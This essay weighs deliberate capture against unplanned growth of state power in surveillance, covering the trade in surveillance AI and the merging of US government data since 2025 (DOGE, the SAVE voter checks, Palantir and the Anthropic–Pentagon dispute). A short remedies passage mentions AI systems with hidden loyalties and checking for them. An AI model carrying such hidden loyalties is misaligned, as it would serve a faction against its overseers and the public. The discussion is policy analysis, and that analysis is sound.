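If surveillance technology itself undermined democracy, we would expect countries to become less democratic after buying it. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international sales of such technology between 2008 and 2021. It divides the buyers into two groups, with mature democracies in one and weak democracies and autocracies in the other.

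| Average per country, 100 largest economies | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All purchases from abroad | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Purchases from China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Purchases from the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as weak democracies and autocracies, mostly because they are richer. After allowing for wealth and distance, the two groups were about equally likely to import it, although weak democracies and autocracies were less likely to import other advanced technology. Compared with its exports of other advanced technology, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to weak democracies and autocracies than to mature democracies, while American sales showed no such bias.

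Weak democracies and autocracies bought more AI from China in years of unrest, and their purchases had not been rising unusually fast beforehand. Their elections tended to become less fair or less peaceful in the same years, so the purchases did not clearly come before the decline. In an article on interest.co.nz, the researchers say they do not interpret their findings as the effect of AI on institutions. They think both changes result from a government's attempt to gain more political control. They also found some signs that governments that bought heavily during unrest were less likely to become mature democracies later.

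Mature democracies showed no such decline in their elections when they bought Chinese systems. This evidence is limited because the data end in 2021, before language models made it easy to read everyone's files, and because a country can hold fair elections while its police misuse cameras. Still, the pattern suggests that the buyer's intentions and institutions matter more than the product. It also limits how much capture can explain, since the countries that bought the most were mature democracies, and most of their purchases probably had ordinary purposes such as fighting crime and managing traffic.

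### Do the two accounts compete?

Deliberate capture and unplanned change compete as explanations of a particular decision. For example, dates can help settle whether a police force bought cameras because of protests. But when used to explain how power shifts over decades, the two often describe different stages of the same process.

Anyone who captures a state takes over systems that other people built, usually for ordinary reasons. China's health codes are a small example. In 2022, people who had lost access to their savings at several rural banks in Henan planned to travel there to protest, and found that their codes had turned red. An official inquiry in Zhengzhou later found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and the city punished five people. Engineers had built the system to control a disease, and a few officials used it against a protest without any new technology.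 The government had not planned this and was embarrassed by it.

Political control also influences everyday products. Chinese police bought facial recognition after protests, and their suppliers then sold more software to shops and offices and began to export. A foreign city that buys one of these products to manage traffic is making a local choice, but the product is available partly because another government wanted to suppress unrest. This process selected for companies with security contracts, which grew faster whatever their founders intended.

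Selection might also favor autocrats who use surveillance. If surveillance does reduce protest, they will tend to last longer than those who don't use it, and others will copy them. Dragu and Lupu reach the related conclusion that governments able to block technologies that help only their opponents are more likely to stay in power. Autocracies that rely more on digital repression do tend to last longer, but that may be only because secure governments have had more time and money to build the systems for it.

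Capture is therefore the better explanation of when and how autocracies use much of their surveillance, but it does not explain well why democracies have so much. A democracy with extensive records and strong courts may still be free, but its next government could misuse those records without having to build them first.

### Different remedies

Deliberate capture and unplanned growth in state power call for different precautions. Guarding against capture means limiting what any one person can do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI companies check their systems for hidden loyalties, that AI used by governments refuse to help with a coup, and that no small group have sole access to the most powerful systems. People worried about unplanned growth will instead want to limit what offices collect and how long they keep it.

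| Remedy | Against capture | Against unplanned growth |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring several independent people to approve powerful uses | Strong while they remain independent | Weak, because each ordinary use looks reasonable |
| Checking AI systems for hidden loyalties | Strong if the checks work | None |
| Deleting records after a fixed time | Useful if it starts before the takeover | Strong |
| Keeping databases separate | Slows a capturer down | Strong, though it may raise costs |
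| End-to-end encryption | Can still work after courts lose their independence | Limits what offices can read |

Some of these measures conflict. Separate databases make it harder for a new ruler to assemble a complete file on anyone, but also for an inspector to notice that an officer has looked up the same person in five of them. Detailed logs of officials' searches help catch misuse, but a ruler could use them to find out which officials had been investigating the ruler's friends. Deleting records can hurt people who later need to prove that they paid a debt or qualified for a pension.

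Legal limits also need someone to enforce them. Glukhin won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but Russia had stopped recognising the court the year before. Anastasopoulos and Lian recommend legal standards too, but they also want democracies to fund encryption and other tools that people can use where the courts will not help them.

Timing matters most for stored data. A new ruler can repeal a deletion rule on the first day, but this will not bring back data already erased. If a city keeps number-plate records for seven days, the new ruler can see where residents drove in the past week. If it keeps them for ten years, the ruler can also see who drove to opposition meetings years earlier, when no one had reason to hide it.

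## Was the merging of US government data since 2025 planned or unplanned?

The US government holds records that people supplied years ago for ordinary reasons, such as paying tax or claiming a pension. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has been merging these records. The merging can be seen as planned, because the president ordered much of it himself, or as unplanned, because earlier governments of both parties had already created almost all of the records.

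### Why the files were separate

In the 1960s, officials proposed a national data centre that would combine several agencies' records, probably using Social Security numbers to tell people apart. The public objected, and the plan failed after critical hearings in Congress. In *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Schwartz and Trujillo (2026) recall that after the McCarthy and Watergate eras, Congress highlighted abuses by officials, who had drawn up enemies lists and snooped on activists and federal employees.

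Congress responded with the Privacy Act of 1974. Under the Act, a federal agency cannot give a person's record to another agency without that person's consent unless an exception applies. One exception covers a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. An agency that changes a record system must publish a notice and give the public at least 30 days to comment on any new use. In 1988 Congress also required a written agreement before agencies match records by computer, and specified that the new law did not authorise a national data bank.

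The Act never kept the files completely apart. Agencies write their own routine uses, and Congress has sometimes required sharing. A 1996 law obliges the immigration service to answer any federal, state or local agency that asks about someone's citizenship or immigration status for a lawful purpose. The administration now relies heavily on that law.

### From government efficiency to immigration

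Schwartz and Trujillo describe three waves of merging. The first began on 20 January 2025, Trump's first day back in office, when he created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and told agencies to give it access to their systems. Elon Musk led the effort. *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information* (Guariglia and Trujillo, 2025) reports that DOGE sought data from dozens of agencies and by April had access to hundreds of pieces of information about people, including tax and health details.

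On 20 March, Trump ordered agencies to share and consolidate their unclassified records. The stated aim, in the order's title, was to stop "waste, fraud, and abuse". In The Washington Post's *DOGE Aims to Pool Federal Data, Putting Personal Information at Risk*, Leland Dudek, then acting head of the Social Security Administration, defended sharing data with DOGE as common sense and responsible stewardship of taxpayers' money. According to a remark quoted in FlowingData's *Ignoring citizens privacy to build a centralized database and track people* (2025), another reason was that the government could not use AI at scale until it had combined its data.

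By May 2025, opponents had filed 14 lawsuits over data at eight agencies, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Immigration DOGE and Data Privacy* (2025). In June, the Supreme Court let DOGE use Social Security data.

The second wave was for immigration enforcement. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) the names and addresses of people whom the government had ordered to leave or was investigating. ICE hoped for data on as many as seven million people. A federal court paused the arrangement that November, according to Guyana Inquirer's *How Donald Trump launched a new push to amass US government data*. The administration also threatened to withhold money from states that would not hand over data about people receiving food assistance.

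The Migration Policy Institute reports that the software company Palantir won a $30 million contract to build a unified database for immigration enforcement. It thinks the administration wants to arrest many people and frighten others into leaving. It also reports warnings that immigrants may stop paying tax if they fear the IRS will share their addresses. Unauthorised immigrants paid nearly $100 billion in federal, state and local taxes in 2022, so an administration interested only in money would have had good reason to leave tax files alone.

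### Checking voters' citizenship

The third wave reached voters through SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements). The D.C. Circuit set out the system's history in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Congress created SAVE in 1986 to check whether non-citizens qualified for certain benefits. Offices usually looked up one person at a time by immigration number, so they could seldom learn anything about people born in the United States.

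On 25 March 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Social Security Administration to help election officials check voters' citizenship. Within two months, the agencies had connected SAVE to Social Security records. Officials could then upload long lists of voters, search by Social Security number and check people who had been citizens since birth. The software uses ordinary record linkage, which requires no language model. It compares each person's name, number and birth date with the Social Security file and reports whether the file lists that person as a citizen.

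In its application to the Supreme Court in *U.S. Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (Sauer, 2026), the government reported that SAVE had confirmed more than 65 million voters in 26 states as citizens and flagged 28,635 as possible non-citizens, or about one for every 2,300 confirmed. Social Security records can be out of date for naturalised citizens, who don't have to report their new status until they want a replacement card or claim a benefit. If the system wrongly flagged one citizen in 5,000 (an invented figure), 65 million checks would produce 13,000 false flags, nearly half the total. Analysts review unresolved cases, but some states still cancelled the registrations of citizens.

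The Justice Department demanded complete voter rolls from 49 states and Washington, D.C. At least 18 states complied, according to Rivas (2026), in *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade*. The department sued 30 other states and Washington, D.C., according to CREW's *The Trump admin wants to put your private data in one place*. It passed the complying states' files to DHS to run through SAVE, and arranged to share voter files with ICE's investigative arm. Participating states agreed to remove, within 45 days, voters whom the department flagged as ineligible.

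Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled against the government over both SAVE and the voter rolls. In June 2026 she found that the expanded SAVE broke the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act. DHS had launched it without first publishing a notice, and DHS staff had recorded in July 2025 that the change did not comply with the Privacy Act. The government argues that the 1996 law overrides those restrictions, and that SAVE removes nobody from the rolls because states decide whom to remove.

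The table shows where the main voting measures stood in early December 2026. The first and last rulings in it are the Supreme Court's orders in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) and *Trump v. California* (2026). Both orders apply only while the lawsuits continue.

| Measure | Main ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded SAVE | Supreme Court, 25 September 2026 | It can operate during the appeal |
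| Justice Department's voter-roll policy | District court, 9 October 2026 | The policy is void, but the government has appealed |
| Federal lists of citizens in each state, ordered in March 2026 | Supreme Court, 24 August 2026 | The injunction against the order is suspended |

### Data the government can buy

Agencies can also buy information that they would need a warrant to demand. Many phone apps pass their users' locations to data brokers, who resell the data. Neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* settled whether an agency needs a warrant to buy it. Immigration agencies bought phone locations during Trump's first term and continued under President Biden. In 2023 the DHS inspector general found that ICE and two other agencies had used such data without completing the required privacy assessments. The House passed a bill in 2024 to restrict these purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

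*AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026) describes what agencies can do once they combine data they have bought with official data. One Palantir app for ICE shows possible deportation targets on a map, opens a file on each person and gives a confidence score for their current address. Epstein, who works for the ACLU of Massachusetts, adds that software from such companies can flag criticism of the administration as suspicious. The article is a campaigning piece based largely on news reports, and it does not establish how much of the data the agencies bought.

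### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

Buying this data is largely legal, so a promise to use AI only lawfully may not prevent mass surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this point in February 2026 during a dispute with the Defense Department, and warned that AI could assemble scattered, harmless-looking records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

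Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. It said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out.

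When talks failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August 2026, a California judge called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

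OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break in February. It said the contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance, so by its account the department's new supplier had limits too. Public evidence does not show whether OpenAI took over Claude's tasks, or that the department had used Claude to watch Americans. The dispute shows how a large customer can influence which AI companies prosper. If suppliers that accept broader terms win the contracts, selection will favour them, but here officials deliberately chose which company to exclude.

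### Was there a plan?

The government's lawyers have argued in court that there was no single plan to collect voter rolls, and accused Judge Sooknanan of calling many separate actions a policy. She replied in *Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had created the policy in response to an executive order, named it and asked government lawyers to approve it. Those lawyers had written that the letters were meant to "compel states to turn over statewide voter lists".

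This is much better evidence of planning than anything in the Dutch benefits scandal. But a government can plan to enforce immigration law, as Trump promised voters he would, without trying to entrench itself. To show capture, critics need evidence that officials used the data to gain or keep power. The Revolving Door Project calls efficiency a "smokescreen" for authoritarian aims, and CREW says the purpose is to consolidate power under Trump. The tests set out earlier help to check these claims.

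### Timing

The change of government best explains when the merging began. Capture usually follows a threat to a ruler, but the merging began on the first day of an administration that had just won an election. If local choice were the cause, we would expect a trigger such as a new deficit, a fraud case or a fall in prices. But wasteful spending was not new in 2025, and cheaper AI cannot explain the change to SAVE, which did not need AI.

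The two executive orders on voting came 19 months and seven months before the November 2026 elections. That timing is consistent with an attempt to influence those elections, but also with a sincere wish for accurate voter rolls. Some of the demand for better citizenship checks predates the administration. Florida and Texas sued the federal government in October 2024 because the old version of SAVE could not answer most of their requests, and Iowa, Indiana and Ohio later joined Florida's suit.

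### Targets

OPB's *The Trump administration is taking state data for immigration push* (June 2025) reported that DHS had received data about people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poorer people, in California, Illinois, Washington state and Washington, D.C. Democrats run all four, but all four also let some non-citizens join a state-funded version of the programme, which is an obvious reason for immigration officers to choose them.

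The Justice Department demanded voter rolls from nearly every state and sued Republican-led states such as Utah as well as Democratic ones, which is evidence against a simple plan to target the opposition. A party trying to keep power would also gain less from wrongly removing voters in states it wins easily than in closely contested ones, so the government's choices in contested states deserve more attention than the national totals.

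Other allegations would be stronger evidence of capture if proved. EPIC, a privacy group, has been investigating whether officials screened federal employees' messages for criticism of Trump. Epstein points to a presidential memorandum of September 2025 on investigating activists, donors and civil society groups, and argues that Palantir's databases could help find them. That shows an opportunity and perhaps a motive. Nobody has yet published a comparison showing that the government used merged data against its critics more often than against other people with similar records.

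### Overseers

In its first week, the administration dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies. Within days it removed the three Democratic members of the board that oversees privacy in counterterrorism programmes, leaving the board without a quorum. Unbreaking's *Data Security*, a timeline of these events, reports that on 31 January DOGE locked staff at the federal personnel office out of their own systems. The same day, David Lebryk, a senior Treasury official with three decades of service, abruptly retired after DOGE asked for unrestricted access.

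This test supports capture more strongly than timing or targets do. Dismissing so few people saved very little money, and inspectors general would have been natural allies in a campaign against fraud. However, the administration replaced officials throughout the government, so the dismissals don't prove that it wanted to protect the data merging specifically. It has also obeyed at least some rulings it disliked. After the June 2026 decision, it switched off the expanded SAVE and appealed, although a court in Florida soon ordered it to restore some features for four states.

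### Spread and growth

Republican-led states adopted the expanded SAVE early. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that states had run more than 33 million voters through it by September 2025. Most states refused to hand their full rolls to the Justice Department. If officials were simply copying a useful tool, we would expect it to spread more evenly between states with different politics. But state officials may also disagree about how common illegal voting is or how much to trust Washington, so this pattern doesn't establish capture either.

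Federal agencies used SAVE far more than states did for voting. Sauer reports that they made over 298 million requests, mostly using Social Security numbers and bulk uploads, after Trump ordered agencies to keep ineligible immigrants from receiving benefits. The president had told the agencies to check benefit claims, which is typically a local choice. The Transportation Department also required states to use the updated system for commercial driving licences. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, this is coercive pressure rather than imitation.

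There is little sign of selection among agencies. ICE received a huge budget increase in 2025, but Congress was paying for deportations and did not wait to see whether merged data worked. The IRS, which has some of the government's best records, lost about a quarter of its staff that year. DOGE had unusually wide access to data, yet by November 2025 the government's personnel chief was saying it no longer existed as a central organisation. Selection may have been stronger among vendors, but testing that would require the bids and evaluations behind their contracts.

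### Older systems

The plan depended heavily on systems built for other purposes. Social Security numbers date from 1936, and states had used SAVE to check voters since 2005. ICE could already find most adults' addresses, and local police had bought plate readers whose data later reached federal agents. Without these systems, DHS could not have expanded SAVE in under two months.

The expansion may become hard to undo. In November 2025, DHS settled the lawsuit by Florida and three allied states by promising that SAVE would keep certain minimum features, including bulk searches. The Florida court can enforce that promise, so it ordered DHS to restore some features for those four states after Judge Sooknanan set the new system aside. A future administration that wanted to separate the files might therefore have to overcome this administration's commitment.

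### What would change the verdict?

Officials planned the merging, but unplanned local choices explain much of why it could happen so quickly. Capture is a plausible explanation for some of the voting measures and the treatment of overseers, but the evidence does not yet show that keeping power was the main aim of the whole programme.

Logs of who searched the merged files could change this assessment. The case for capture would be much stronger if ICE's investigators used voter files mainly to look for opposition organisers, and weaker if they searched only for people when there was evidence that they had voted illegally. Researchers could also compare voters whom states removed with similar voters who stayed on the rolls, checking how many were citizens and whether the errors were concentrated in competitive districts.

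The next change of party in the White House will be another test. If a Democratic president keeps the expanded SAVE for benefit checks and leaves tax and immigration files connected, the merging will have outlasted the people who planned it. If the new administration separates the files, it will still matter whether agencies and contractors delete the copies they already have.
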